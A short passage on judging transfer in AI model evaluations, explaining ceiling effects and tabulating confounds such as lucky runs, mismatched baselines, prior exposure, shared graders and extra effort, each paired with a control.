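A benchmark can't show much improvement when the model already scores near 100%. If a study trains a model on web tasks and finds no gain on a coding benchmark where it already scored 97%, that result is weak evidence that the training didn't transfer.

| Alternative explanation | Effect on apparent transfer | Control |
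|---|---|---|
| Lucky tasks or attempts | Up or down | Paired tests, repeated attempts, pooled benchmarks |
| Lucky training run | Up or down | Several runs with different seeds |
| Mismatched baseline | Up if the baseline is too low, down if too high | Both models on the same machines with the same settings |
| Prior exposure | Up | Tasks released after the data was collected |
| Shared tools or graders | Up | Different tools, harness and grader |
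| More effort | Usually up | Equal tokens, steps and cost |
| Score near 0% | Up if the model only learns to finish, otherwise down | Tasks with a middling starting score |
| Score near 100% | Down | Harder tasks |
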